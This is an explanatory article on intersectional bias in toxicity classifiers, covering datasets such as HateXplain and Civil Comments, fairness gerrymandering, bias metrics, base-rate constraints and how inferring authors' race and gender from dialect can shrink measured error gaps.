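# Intersectional Bias in Toxicity Classifiers: Error Gaps for Combined Identities

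## Toxicity classifiers, their errors and combined identities

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores text for toxicity, abuse or hate and flags it if the score passes a set threshold. Publishers and social networks use these programs to moderate comments, and researchers use them to measure abuse in collections too large for people to read. Every classifier makes mistakes, and these can affect some groups more than others. With intersectional bias, a classifier may make more mistakes on comments from or about Black men, for instance, than its separate results for Black people and for men would suggest.

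### From labels to decisions

Most toxicity classifiers are trained on human judgements. People label a sample of comments, and a model learns which features of the text go with each label, then scores comments that nobody has labelled. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) used about 25,000 tweets containing words or phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. At least three crowd workers classified each tweet as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and the majority decided its label. Only 5% of the tweets were labelled hate speech, while 76% were labelled offensive and about 17% neither.

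The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to predict the labels from word sequences, grammar, sentiment scores and similar features. It put almost 40% of the hateful tweets in a milder category, and it labeled about 5% of the offensive tweets and 2% of the harmless ones hateful. The model would probably make more errors on new tweets, because the researchers tested the final version on the same tweets they had trained it on.

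That model chose the most likely of three categories. Many other classifiers return a single score, usually between 0 and 1, and let the user decide which scores count as toxic. A site that flags everything above 0.5 will catch more abuse than one that flags everything above 0.9, but it will also flag more harmless comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) warned in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that the choice of threshold can drastically change the result of a bias test. If a model gives slightly higher scores to harmless comments about one group, the difference may do no harm at a high threshold but cause repeated false alarms at a lower one.

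For most of the past decade, the standard research tool was Perspective API, a free service that scores short texts for toxicity. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Some compared it with other classifiers, while others used it to measure online incivility, filter language models' training text, or grade their output.

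A toxicity score of 0.7, a common cut-off in research, does not mean that 70% of readers would object to the comment, and it does not measure how severe the comment is. Scores also change between versions of the model, which Jigsaw retrained without a public log of changes. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark, with a later version, the number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

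Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and it offers no direct help with moving to a replacement. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. After the shutdown, however, nobody will be able to use it to score new test sentences, and its published error rates will be only a historical record.

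Platforms are also turning to large language models, which can judge a comment against a written policy without first training on thousands of labelled examples. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, describe their use in labelling training data, judging difficult comments, helping human reviewers and auditing other systems. Running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so platforms tend to use smaller classifiers for most posts and keep the large model for sarcasm and other unclear cases. Prompted models are also biased. In research that Kath and colleagues review, models tuned only to follow instructions labelled too few comments as abusive, while models tuned on human feedback, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too many. Those models are several generations old, but newer ones still either flag a comment or let it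 pass, so researchers can count their errors in the same way.

### What the labels mean

"Toxic" is a broader word than "hateful". Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw count a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that would make someone want to leave the conversation. A comment can be toxic without referring to any group. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. Davidson and colleagues used "offensive" for language that contains slurs or curses without expressing hatred of a group, as when people quote rap lyrics.

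The label "abusive" has a more practical origin. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, gave crowd workers seven labels with written definitions and found that they often confused offensive, abusive and aggressive language. The researchers merged these three labels into "abusive" and dropped "cyberbullying", which workers seldom chose. That left "abusive", "hateful", "normal" and "spam".

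What counts as an error depends on these boundaries. A friendly tweet full of swear words may be correctly labelled "offensive" under one scheme but be a false positive under another that covers only hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues found papers that set out to study hate speech but measured it with Perspective's toxicity score, without acknowledging the difference. The boundary can also depend on who is targeted. Davidson and colleagues noticed that coders treated racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist words as offensive, so it is unclear how they would label abuse of a Black woman that is both racist and sexist.

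### False positives and false negatives

Suppose that a classifier screens 1,000 comments, of which human readers have labelled 100 as toxic. The numbers here are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not toxic | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

In the table, the classifier wrongly flags 45 of the 900 non-toxic comments, a false positive rate of 5%. It misses 20 of the 100 toxic comments, a false negative rate of 20%. Overall accuracy is 93.5%, which doesn't show how much worse the classifier does on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones. When abuse is rare, many of the flagged comments can be harmless even if the false positive rate is low. Here, 45 of the 125 flagged comments were harmless, more than a third.

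The flag rate, 12.5% in this example, is the share of all comments that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly, so it is not an error rate. It depends partly on the base rate, the share of comments that human readers labelled toxic, which is 10% here. If one group's comments have a higher base rate than another's, a classifier with the same error rates for both groups will usually flag a larger share of the first group's comments.

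False positives and false negatives can both harm the same community. A false positive removes a harmless comment or holds it for review, which harms the writer and the people who would have read it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective tends to wrongly flag reclaimed slurs and replies that condemn hate. A false negative leaves abuse visible to the person it attacks, and abuse can also drive people out of a discussion.

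A classifier can easily do well on one error rate by doing badly on the other. Röttger and colleagues tested SiftNinja, a commercial product, which correctly passed every neutral sentence that named a group, such as a statement that the speaker lives with two of its members, but caught only 7.9% of explicit declarations of hatred. Perspective caught 98.6% of those declarations but wrongly flagged about 16% of the neutral sentences.

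### Author, target and mention

A Black man can write a comment, be attacked in one, or just be mentioned in one. If he is the author, the usual worry is that the classifier flags his harmless posts too often. If he is the target, it may miss the attack. If the comment only mentions him, the words "black" and "man" may cause a false positive. Perspective made this last kind of error in 2017, when it gave high scores to phrases such as "I am a gay black woman", although there the speaker is both the author and the person mentioned. Davidson and colleagues found a similar overlap in a tweet that their classifier got wrong, in which a self-described gay man praised an openly queer actor.

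Perspective receives only the text, with no information about who sent it or to whom. Any difference in how it scores authors must therefore come from what they write about and how they write it. One such source is African American English, a dialect that many but not all African Americans speak.

The datasets commonly used in this field record different identities, which limits what researchers can study with each. Founta and colleagues collected 80,000 tweets with five judgements on each, and Davidson and colleagues released 24,802 labelled tweets. Neither set of labels includes the tweet writers' race or gender, so anyone studying the writers has to infer both. The people who labelled the Founta tweets came from 114 countries, with 48% from Venezuela and 9.8% from the United States, which matters for studies of how readers judge an American dialect.

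*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of 20,148 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. Annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and marked the communities it attacks and the words that led to their decision. A post can have several targets, and one published example attacks both women and Africans. However, the final list of ten communities includes women but not men, so researchers cannot use it to directly identify abuse of Black men.

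HateXplain also shows why the labels in such datasets are a fallible reference point. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a new model disagreed with the labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these disagreements and judged 335 of the labels problematic. They did not review the posts where the model and labels agreed, so the dataset's overall error rate can't be calculated from this figure.

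Borkan and colleagues released Civil Comments, a dataset of 1.8 million comments rated for toxicity. Raters also tagged 450,000 of the comments with the identities mentioned in the text. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), the comments come from English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. The data give the proportion of raters who called a comment toxic, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off, such as a majority, before counting errors. Of all comments, 8% are labelled toxic, compared with 15% of those that mention men, 14% of those that mention women and 28% of those that mention homosexual people. These percentages describe labels for single attributes and don't measure a classifier's errors.

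HateCheck, the test suite by Röttger and colleagues, consists of 3,728 short examples, most of them generated from templates. Sentences from the same template differ only in the group they name. The suite includes both hateful sentences and harmless ones that resemble them. It covers women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants as separate groups, but does not test combinations such as Black women.

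### Why results for single attributes can mislead

The idea of intersectionality comes from law. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) examined how American courts handled discrimination claims by Black women. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a layoff based on seniority. The court would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired white women before 1964. It dismissed the race claim and recommended that the women join another suit.

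Crenshaw compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where a car from any direction, or several cars at once, can cause an accident. She wrote that Black women often experience "double-discrimination", the combined effect of practices that disadvantage people by race and by sex. On this additive reading, the sum of the two effects predicts how Black women fare. But sometimes, she wrote, they face discrimination specifically as Black women, which is "not the sum of race and sex discrimination". On this interactive reading, the separate effects leave a remainder unexplained, which statisticians call an interaction.

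For a classifier, the remainder can be positive or negative, and the group with the worst result is not necessarily Black women. For example, researchers have found a marked disparity in hate speech labels for tweets linked to African American men. Good results for two groups, such as Black people and men, do not guarantee a good result for people who belong to both.

Suppose a classifier is tested on equal numbers of harmless comments by Black men, Black women, white men and white women. It wrongly flags 12% of the comments by Black men and by white women, but only 4% of those by Black women and by white men. The false positive rate is then 8% for Black people, white people, men and women alike. Separate audits by race and by gender would find no gap, although the classifier wrongly flags Black men three times as often as Black women.

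*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) cites an example from outside text, in which systems that classify people's gender had larger disparities in accuracy for Black women than for women or Black people taken separately. Researchers have often not looked for such patterns. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) examined 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms. Only 16 of the algorithms could handle more than a two-way split such as white and non-white, and only seven of the papers reported results on more than one axis of identity.

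Part of the difficulty is that dividing comments by race and then by gender leaves fewer comments from which to estimate each error rate. A similar problem arose in *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, another case that Crenshaw discusses. The judges let a Black woman support her claim only with statistics about Black women, and the company employed too few of them for the figures to show discrimination.

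## How an error gap for a combined group is calculated

Separate audits by race and by gender can miss a large error gap between combined groups, as the earlier example of four groups of authors showed. The invented counts below are a stronger example. A classifier screens 1,000 non-toxic comments by each group and wrongly flags some of them.

| | Men | Women | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 240 of 2,000 (12%) |
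| White | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 240 of 2,000 (12%) |
| Black and white | 240 of 2,000 (12%) | 240 of 2,000 (12%) | 480 of 4,000 (12%) |

The classifier has a false positive rate of 12% for each race and each gender, but it wrongly flags Black men and white women five times as often as it does Black women and white men.

In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this pattern after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Fairness gerrymandering can be deliberate or accidental. The researchers found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data on crime in local communities, though they did not test online comments. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which common fairness algorithms often satisfied a test on single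 attributes but left substantial violations for combined groups.

If race and gender are each recorded as two categories, an auditor can check all four combined groups. Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about computation, no fast method can always find an unfairly treated group when there are too many to check one by one, but ordinary learning algorithms can often find one in practice.

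### Why finer groups show larger gaps

A constituent group's false positive rate is a weighted average of the rates for its combined groups:

FPR(Black people) = w × FPR(Black men) + (1 − w) × FPR(Black women)

Here FPR is the false positive rate and w is the share of Black people's non-toxic comments that men wrote. In the table, w is one half, which gives a rate of 12% for Black people. If men had written three quarters of the comments, that rate would be 16%, even with the same rates for Black men and Black women. The same formula works for false negative rates, with shares of the toxic comments as the weights.

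The error rate for a race or gender is an average of the rates for the combined groups within it, so it can't be higher than the highest of those rates or lower than the lowest. The largest gap among combined groups is therefore at least as large as the largest gap on a single attribute. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) proved a version of this for the ratio between groups' outcome rates, and *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) extended it to error rates. If an auditor finds that the rates for all four combined groups lie within three points of each other, the rates for each race and each gender must too. But the combined groups can still differ by more than three points when the races and genders don't, as the table shows.

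The weights can also reverse the direction of a single-attribute gap. Foulds and colleagues give an example about university admissions, with numbers adapted from a study of kidney stone treatments. Applicants of gender A are admitted more often than those of gender B within both race 1 (93% against 87%) and race 2 (73% against 69%). Overall, however, gender B has the higher admission rate (83% against 78%), because three quarters of the gender A applicants belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rate. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Even when it occurs here, the largest gap between combined groups is 24 points, compared with 16 for race and 5 for gender.

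A larger gap for combined groups is thus partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose another classifier wrongly flags 14% of harmless comments by Black men, 10% by Black women, 8% by white men and 4% by white women, and that the groups are equal in size. The gap is 6 points by race, 4 points by gender and 10 points between Black men and white women. The two separate gaps fully account for the 10 points, because the rate is 6 points higher for Black authors among both men and women, and 4 points higher for men in both races. A researcher could still truthfully report that the largest gap appears only when race and gender are combined.

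Black men still lose the most comments in this case. *Understanding unequal ageing* discusses the same problem in health research. It criticises the assumption that intersectionality refers only to multiplicative effects and that their absence disproves it. It reports that large health differences between combined groups are common and mostly additive. A researcher has to test for an interaction to learn whether a classifier treats Black men in a way that its treatment of Black people and of men would not predict.

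### Testing for an interaction

On the scale of differences, the interaction is:

FPR(Black men) − FPR(Black women) − FPR(white men) + FPR(white women)

This is the gender gap among Black authors minus the gender gap among white authors. For the second classifier it is 14 − 10 − 8 + 4, or zero. For the first it is 20 − 4 − 4 + 20, or 32 points, because the gender gap is 16 points in both groups but in opposite directions.

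Rates can also be compared using ratios or odds ratios, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the corresponding formulas. The odds are the share of comments wrongly flagged divided by the share correctly passed. To see why the choice of measure matters, suppose a third classifier has false positive rates of 2% for white women, 4% for Black women, 6% for white men and 10% for Black men.

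| Scale | Rate for Black men if there were no interaction | Measured interaction | Value that means no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 8% | +2 points | 0 |
| Ratio | 12% | 0.83 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | 11.5% | 0.85 | 1 |

The classifier flags Black men more often than the separate gaps predict when the gaps are calculated as differences, but less often when they are calculated as ratios or odds ratios. All three calculations are correct and use the same four numbers.

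This problem arises whenever two factors both influence an outcome. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that the effect of one will then always vary with the other on at least one of the two main scales, additive or multiplicative, so a report of "an interaction" means little unless it names the scale. But *Annual Research Review* points out, in a discussion of developmental disorders, that the direction of the interaction does not depend on the scale if an effect runs in opposite directions in two groups. In the first classifier, for example, the interaction is 32 points as a difference, 25 as a ratio and 36 as an odds ratio, and on every scale Black men and white women fare worse than the separate effects would predict.

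Many researchers use the odds ratio scale without deliberately choosing it, because they fit a logistic regression with a term that multiplies race by gender. *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* notes that this term tests for a multiplicative interaction, whereas the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman and others prefer the additive scale. *Annual Research Review* also recommends the additive scale, which uses differences, for public health, but argues for the multiplicative scale for understanding a mechanism that works in stages. For content moderation, differences seem the better default because they give the number of extra harmless comments removed per hundred. Sampling error can also produce an apparent interaction, especially when the groups are small.

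Finding an interaction between race and gender also does not show what caused it. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (Bulbulia, 2024) distinguishes the question of whether an effect varies between existing groups from the question of what two interventions do together. Comparing error rates by author answers only the first question, because nobody has changed the authors' race or gender, and the four groups may write about different things. An identity-swap test is closer to an experiment because it changes only the identity named in a sentence. If changing "white" to "Black" raises the toxicity score of a sentence about men more than it does for an otherwise identical sentence about women, the words themselves must be responsible.

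### Single numbers for many groups

With four or more groups, researchers usually condense the error rates into one number. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Of the 26 measures that met its criteria, 22 compare groups in one of three ways: in pairs, each against a background such as the whole test set, or all at once. Measures that make the same comparison can still differ in the rate or score they use, and in whether they subtract or divide. Many of the pairwise measures were defined for just two groups, typically men and women or white and non-white people. The table applies four common measures, and one that accounts for group size, to the first classifier.

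| Measure of false positives | Formula | By race or by gender | Four combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pairwise gap | highest rate − lowest rate | 0 | 16 points |
| False positive equality difference (FPED) | sum of \|overall rate − group's rate\| | 0 | 32 points |
| Worst-to-best ratio | lowest rate / highest rate | 1 | 0.2 |
| Differential fairness (ε) | ln(highest rate / lowest rate) | 0 | 1.61 |
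| Subgroup fairness (γ) | largest value of group's share × \|overall rate − group's rate\| | 0 | 0.02 |

The largest pairwise gap is the easiest to interpret, but it ignores every group between the two extremes. It also doesn't show the general level of error, since rates of 1% and 17% give the same gap as rates of 41% and 57%. Some researchers account for both false positives and missed positives in one measure. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating synthetic text, calculates the gaps in false positive rate and true positive rate (the share of positive cases that a model correctly identifies) and reports the larger one.

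Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw introduced FPED in 2018, together with a counterpart for false negatives called FNED. Both are still in use. *C2PO* (2025), a study of bias in large language models, adds them together and calls the total "Bias". This total counts a gap in wrongful flags the same as an equal gap in missed abuse. It also doesn't show which groups are worse off, because the formula ignores the sign of each difference.

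FPED also tends to grow with the number of groups. For the second classifier, it is 6 points by race and 12 points for the four combined groups. If an auditor split each race at random into two halves with identical error rates, the figure for race would also double to 12 points, with no change to the classifier. Dividing by the number of groups removes this problem. A weakness that is harder to fix is that a useless model can get a perfect score, as *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) points out. A classifier that flags every comment has a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero for every group, so FPED and FNED are both zero.

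Dividing error rates instead of subtracting them reveals gaps that look small in percentage points. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) divides the lowest rate among all combined groups by the highest, so 1 means equality. The paper applies this to a model that predicts whether law students passed the bar exam, where a false negative is someone who passed but was predicted to fail. The false negative rate was lower for women overall (0.6%) than for men (1.7%), but the rate for Black women was 3.9%, more than twice the 1.5% for white men. Asian women had the lowest rate, 0.24%, and Black men had the highest, 6.5%. The resulting ratio was 0.036, compared with about 0.4 for either race or gender alone.

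A ratio of success rates can give a very different impression of a model than a ratio of error rates, even though both are correct. The same model correctly identified 99.8% of the Asian women who passed and 93.5% of the Black men, a ratio of 0.94. The ratio of error rates also becomes unstable when one rate is close to zero.

Differential fairness, the measure that Foulds and colleagues proposed, uses ratios too. A classifier is ε-differentially fair if, for every pair of combined groups a and b:

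e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | group a) / P(outcome | group b) ≤ e^ε

Here P is the probability of an outcome, such as being flagged, and e is about 2.718. An ε of zero means equal rates. The researchers modelled the measure on the 80% rule, an American guideline for employment discrimination. Under this rule, there is evidence of adverse impact if one group's rate of a favourable outcome is less than 80% of another's. That threshold corresponds to an ε of 0.22.

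The original measure compares outcome rates, which here are flag rates, so a classifier could score badly for correctly finding more abuse in one group's comments. Morina and colleagues replaced the outcome rates with false positive or true positive rates. For false positives, the smallest ε that satisfies the condition is the logarithm of the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, so it contains the same information as the worst-to-best ratio and is equally unstable. When they audited a model that predicts income from census data, dividing people by age, gender and race, they obtained an ε of 8.14 for false positives, which means that one group's estimated rate was about 3,400 times another's. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the lower one must have been below 0.03%.

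Kearns and colleagues avoid such extremes by multiplying each group's difference from the overall rate by the group's share of the data. (The 0.02 in the table assumes that the test set contains only the 4,000 non-toxic comments.) They defend the weighting because nobody can reliably estimate rates for tiny groups. Foulds and colleagues object that the weighting makes the unfair treatment of minorities count for less. In their example, a favourable outcome has a probability of 0.8 for the majority and 0.1 for a minority. If the minority makes up half the population, γ is 0.175. If it makes up 1%, γ falls to 0.007, while ε stays at 2.08. Gohar and Cheng share the objection, but note that differential fairness and worst-to-best ratios are more affected by sparse data.

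The comparison group can matter as much as the formula. The first classifier's false positive rate for Black women is 8 points lower than the overall rate and 16 points lower than the rate for white women. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) presents a search that makes the narrower comparison, for example between Black women and women who are not Black. The search looks for the subgroup with the most significant difference and adjusts for the number of subgroups searched, since the largest of many gaps can easily be due to chance.

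Czarnowska and colleagues describe a version of the background comparison that keeps a separate result for each group, because no single number shows which group is affected and by how much. For race and gender, this version gives only four error rates, which readers can use to calculate any of the measures above.

### Comparing scores without a threshold

All these measures depend on the threshold at which a classifier flags a comment. Borkan and colleagues wanted measures that do not, and based them on the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A value of 1 means that some threshold separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The researchers divide comments into those that mention an identity, the subgroup, and all the rest, the background. They then calculate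 three AUCs:

| Measure | Toxic comments from | Non-toxic comments from | Problem that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | subgroup | subgroup | The model cannot tell toxic from harmless comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | background | subgroup | Harmless comments about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | subgroup | background | Toxic comments about the group score too low, so false negatives are likely |

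An early version of Perspective shows why one AUC is not enough. On simple template sentences containing the word "homosexual", its subgroup AUC was 0.98, so it almost always ranked the toxic sentences above the harmless ones. But its BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with that word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. Both AUCs cover a single attribute and measure how the scores are ordered, not the error rate at any threshold.

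Pinned AUC, an earlier measure from the same team, was meant to summarize bias in one figure. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, explains that pinned AUC's ability to reveal bias depended heavily on how toxic and non-toxic labels were distributed across identity terms. The three newer AUCs do not have this weakness, but they can miss bias that matters in use. In a simulation by Borkan and colleagues, every score for a subgroup was slightly too high, yet the BPSN AUC was still 0.99 because a perfect threshold still existed. A site with a slightly lower threshold would have wrongly flagged the subgroup more often. The researchers added another measure, the average equality gap, which compares toxic comments only with other toxic comments and non-toxic comments only with other non-toxic ones. It ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, with zero as the ideal, and reached 0.42 in this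 simulation. None of the measures changed when a subgroup's scores were more spread out but had the same average, with no overlap between toxic and non-toxic scores.

An AUC for Black people is not an average of the AUCs for Black men and Black women. Suppose a model gives toxic comments about Black men a score of 0.9 and harmless ones 0.8, but gives toxic comments about Black women 0.3 and harmless ones 0.2. It ranks every pair correctly within each group, so both subgroup AUCs are 1. But if the groups are equal in size, the subgroup AUC for Black people is only 0.75, because harmless comments about Black men score higher than toxic comments about Black women. The single-attribute result is therefore worse than either combined result, which cannot happen with error rates. At a threshold of 0.5, the same model would flag every comment about Black men and none about Black women. The BPSN and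 BNSP AUCs can reveal such differences in scores between groups if researchers calculate them for the combined groups.

### How base rates constrain error rates

Groups can have different error rates partly because their base rates differ. The link between the two runs through the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged comments that are toxic according to the reference labels. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed it in one equation:

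FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate and FNR is its false negative rate. The equation follows from counting comments. Suppose that 100 of a group's 1,000 comments are toxic and that the classifier misses 20% of them, so it catches 80. If its PPV is 0.8, those 80 are four fifths of the comments it flags, so it also wrongly flags 20 of the 900 non-toxic comments, a false positive rate of 2.2%. Now suppose that 200 of another group's 1,000 comments are toxic. With the same PPV and false negative rate, the classifier catches 160 toxic comments and wrongly flags 40 of the 800 non-toxic comments, a false positive rate of 5%.

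So if two groups have different base rates and the classifier has the same PPV for both, at least one of its error rates must differ between them, unless it has no false positives in either group. Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had accused it of bias because its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants, while its makers replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Both were right about the numbers. The base rates differed, with 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants recorded as reoffending.

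The equation leaves open which quantity should differ between groups. One could equalise false positive rates by letting false negative rates differ, but in the COMPAS data this would have missed about 70% of Black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that accepting unequal PPVs may sometimes be better. If a toxicity classifier had a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20% for everyone, its PPV would be 0.64 for a group with a base rate of 10% and 0.8 for a group with a base rate of 20%. Flags would then be wrong 36% of the time for comments from the first group and 20% of the time for comments from the second.

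A difference in base rates can justify an error gap if the difference has genuine causes, there is a good case for keeping PPV equal, and the gap is no larger than the equation requires. The last condition is easy to check. In the first example, the false positive rates were 20% for Black men and 4% for Black women. With a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 20% for both groups, half of all comments by Black men would have to be toxic, compared with one in six comments by Black women. If the difference in the labelled data is smaller, base rates explain only part of the gap. The check requires a base rate for each combined group because base rates, like error rates, can differ between combined groups even when the averages for race and gender are equal.

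A difference in base rates does not excuse an error gap if the difference comes from biased labels. Suppose that in the group with 200 toxic labels per 1,000 comments, only 100 of those comments are really toxic and readers misjudged the other 100. The classifier flags 80% of both sets of 100, plus 40 of the remaining 800 comments. Measured against the labels, its false positive rate is still 5%, as the equation predicts for a base rate of 20%. In reality, it has flagged 120 of 900 harmless comments, or 13.3%, and 60% of its flags are wrong. Because of the biased labels, 80 of those 120 errors are counted as correct flags, and the other 40 seem justified by the group's base rate.

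Chouldechova warned of a similar problem in her own data, which recorded only the offenders who were caught. If the police catch people from some groups more often than others, an assessment based on those records may be misleading. Borkan and colleagues also assume reliable labels, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. They rely on it less by testing on template sentences that are meant to be clearly toxic or clearly harmless, with equal numbers of each.

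## Assigning people to groups and measuring small ones

Few tweet datasets record users' race or gender. To calculate a false positive rate for Black men, for example, researchers usually infer both, often from the tweet itself. Wrong guesses can make the measured error gap smaller or larger than the real one. The combined groups also tend to be small, which makes their estimated error rates unreliable.

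### Inferring race from dialect

Many studies of tweets use AAE as a stand-in for race and detect it with a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) introduced in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. Twitter profiles contain little reliable information about race, and many of the names on them are obviously not real. The researchers therefore started from the places where people tweeted:

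1. They collected public tweets from 2013 with a location in the United States, and matched each location to a census blockgroup, an area with typically 600 to 3,000 residents. After they removed retweets, links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, among other things, 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users remained.
2. For each user, they averaged the shares of Black, white, Hispanic and Asian residents in the areas the user tweeted from.
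3. They fitted a statistical model with four vocabularies, one for each of these populations. Each tweet is a mixture of the four, and the mixture tends to resemble the user's local population but can differ from one tweet to the next.
4. The fitting procedure repeatedly reassigned every word to one of the vocabularies, based on the user's local population, the other words in the tweet and the word's use across all tweets.
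5. A tweet's AAE score is the share of its words that end up in the African American vocabulary.

A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can therefore get a low AAE score if its wording is more typical of white neighbourhoods. To check the model, Blodgett and colleagues looked for known features of AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect its pronunciation, 30 were at least as likely in the African American vocabulary as in the others. The "habitual be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in tweets by users with high AAE scores as in tweets by users with high white-vocabulary scores.

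These checks support using the model to detect dialect, but they do not show that it identifies Black people. The researchers call the neighbourhood figures a "rough proxy" for an author's likely demographics. Black authors who write in SAE fall into the comparison group, and some AAE speakers are not Black. Only a small share of tweets had a usable location, and the vocabulary dates from 2013.

The cut-off also matters. Blodgett and colleagues kept only users with a score of at least 80% for their own collection of AAE tweets. Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, classified single tweets and accepted any score above 50%, which gave them more tweets but probably less certain classifications.

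### Inferring gender, guessing from profiles and asking

To infer gender, Maronikolakis and colleagues trained a classifier on tweets whose authors had reported their gender, and used only predictions with confidence above 0.8. In tests, 78.4% of the tweets classified as masculine came from men, and 79.5% of those classified as feminine came from women. These percentages depend on the share of tweets written by men, which was about 41% in the source data. If that share had been 25%, about 63% of the tweets classified as masculine would have come from men.

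Such a classifier measures how closely a tweet's wording resembles that of the men or women in its training data. Tweets by a woman whose style is more common among men will often end up in the masculine group. The published counts also look doubtful. For the Davidson tweets, the paper lists 2,716 masculine tweets but 3,157 that are both masculine and AAE, which is impossible if the researchers applied the same rules to both groups.

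Annotators can instead guess the author's race and gender from a profile's photo, name and description. This measures how other people perceive the author. It suits a study of human moderators, who may react to the same cues, but it is less useful for studying a classifier that receives only the text. It also leaves out anonymous accounts, whose owners may write differently from people who show their faces.

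Self-reports are the closest measure of how people identify, and they don't depend on the wording of the comments under test. But survey respondents may not be typical of the platform's users, and their answers depend on the options offered. For example, the data Maronikolakis and colleagues used has only two genders. Self-reports are also scarce, so researchers often use them to train or check an inference method instead of replacing it.

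### How wrong assignments shrink a gap

A combined group includes mistakes from both the race and gender inferences. Suppose the dialect model identifies Black authors as accurately as the gender classifier identifies men, about 79% of the time, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. Then only about 62% of the tweets in the AAE and masculine group come from Black men (0.79 × 0.79). The figure for race is an assumption, since Maronikolakis and colleagues report no comparable test for race.

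Now suppose that a toxicity classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments by Black men and 10% of those by everyone else. The measured rate for the inferred group is:

0.62 × 20% + 0.38 × 10% = 16.2%

The true gap is 10 points, but the measured gap is only 6.2, even if the comparison group contains no Black men at all. If Black men wrote 5% of the comments in the comparison group, its rate rises to 10.5% and the gap falls to 5.7 points. In general:

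measured gap = (Black men's share of the inferred group − their share of the comparison group) × true gap

Errors in inferring people's groups shrink a measured interaction more than a gap on one attribute. The earlier classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments by Black men and white women, and 4% of those by Black women and white men. If the inferences of race and gender are each right 79% of the time for every group, the measured rates are 14.7% and 9.3%. The interaction falls from 32 points to about 11, roughly a third of its true size, whereas a gap by race or gender alone would keep 58% of its size. A study with inferred groups can therefore miss an interaction while still finding a racial gap.

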